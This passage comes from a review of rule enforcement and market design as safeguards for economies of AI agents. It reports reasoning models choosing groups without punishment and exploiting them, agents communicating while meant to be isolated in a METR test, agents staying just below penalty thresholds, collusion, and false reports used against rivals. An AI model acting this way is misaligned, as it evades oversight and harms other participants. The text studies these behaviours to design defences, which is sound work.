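Removal is a weak penalty if agents can go elsewhere. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models played a game in which group members decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. They could join a group that punished those who contributed too little or one that did not. According to a summary in *PAVE* (2026), models trained to reason at length consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the other group and cooperated. *PAVE* adds that earlier experiments of this kind had not tested what happens to compliance when enforcement stops partway through. Such a test would show whether agents had come to follow a norm or were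 only avoiding penalties.

### Designed economies for agents

Some researchers want enforced rules to become a main safeguard for AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to form a new layer of the economy, trading with one another too fast for people to supervise. They want people to design this layer's rules and its links to the human economy before it emerges by accident. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that they link to automated trading.

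*Distributional AGI Safety*, mostly by the same researchers, turns this into a safety plan. It describes market design as the "primary layer" of protection, alongside safety standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation. Software would control which data and tools an agent could access. Agents would pay a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that filled a shared database with redundant text would pay a higher fee, like the charge for using the commons.

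Each agent would also have an identity that it could not forge, linked to a legal owner. This is necessary because an agent whose reputation had fallen to 0.13 in Ye and Steinhardt's work could otherwise register under a new name and start again at 0.67.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose separating agent markets from the open internet and from critical infrastructure, with monitored gateways between them. Designers cannot assume this separation will hold. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a test were communicating with one another when they were supposed to be isolated.

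### Bad aims and gaps in the rules

The main disagreement is over how far rules can make up for agents with bad aims. *Institutional AI* argues that agents can be purely selfish, as long as obeying the rules is in their interest. Tomašev and colleagues think that a market's safety depends partly on the agents in it, and they would require each agent to meet standards individually before taking part.

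The more cautious position seems right, because a penalty can only take away something the agent wants to keep. In the Cournot market, a five-round suspension costs a firm about 7,200 in competitive profit, far more than the 356 per round it gains by dividing the market. But the suspension would not deter an agent that expected to gain 10,000 from a single violation, or one that did not care about profit. Only a check that detected the action and blocked it in advance would stop such an agent.

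Different problems also need different rules. According to *Institutional AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues on the risks of groups of AI agents distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. An instruction may be enough to prevent miscoordination, since agents that only need to agree on a file format gain nothing by using a different one. Collusion is harder to prevent because it benefits those who take part. Agents in conflict can use penalties against each other, as bad actors did when they reported their competitors.

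Even when rules are well enforced, careful agents may lose business to careless ones because safety checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another proposal for agent economies, acknowledges that its rules against monopoly do not specifically address the disadvantage careful agents face.

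Agents may also learn exactly what triggers a penalty and stay just short of it. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep the triggers secret, as financial auditors do. *Institutional AI* instead publishes its complete rules so that outsiders can check how the program applies them. However, the notices it reproduces name the monitored patterns without giving the thresholds, so the experiment does not show how the system would handle agents that knew the thresholds. A designer could keep only the detection methods secret and announce what is forbidden and how large the fines are, since agents must know this for fines to deter them. But outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether the authority was treating everyone fairly.

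Somebody also has to run the identity register, hold the deposits and decide who has broken the rules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could take control of these jobs. They could then shut out rivals, as Ye and Steinhardt's bad actors did with false reports.
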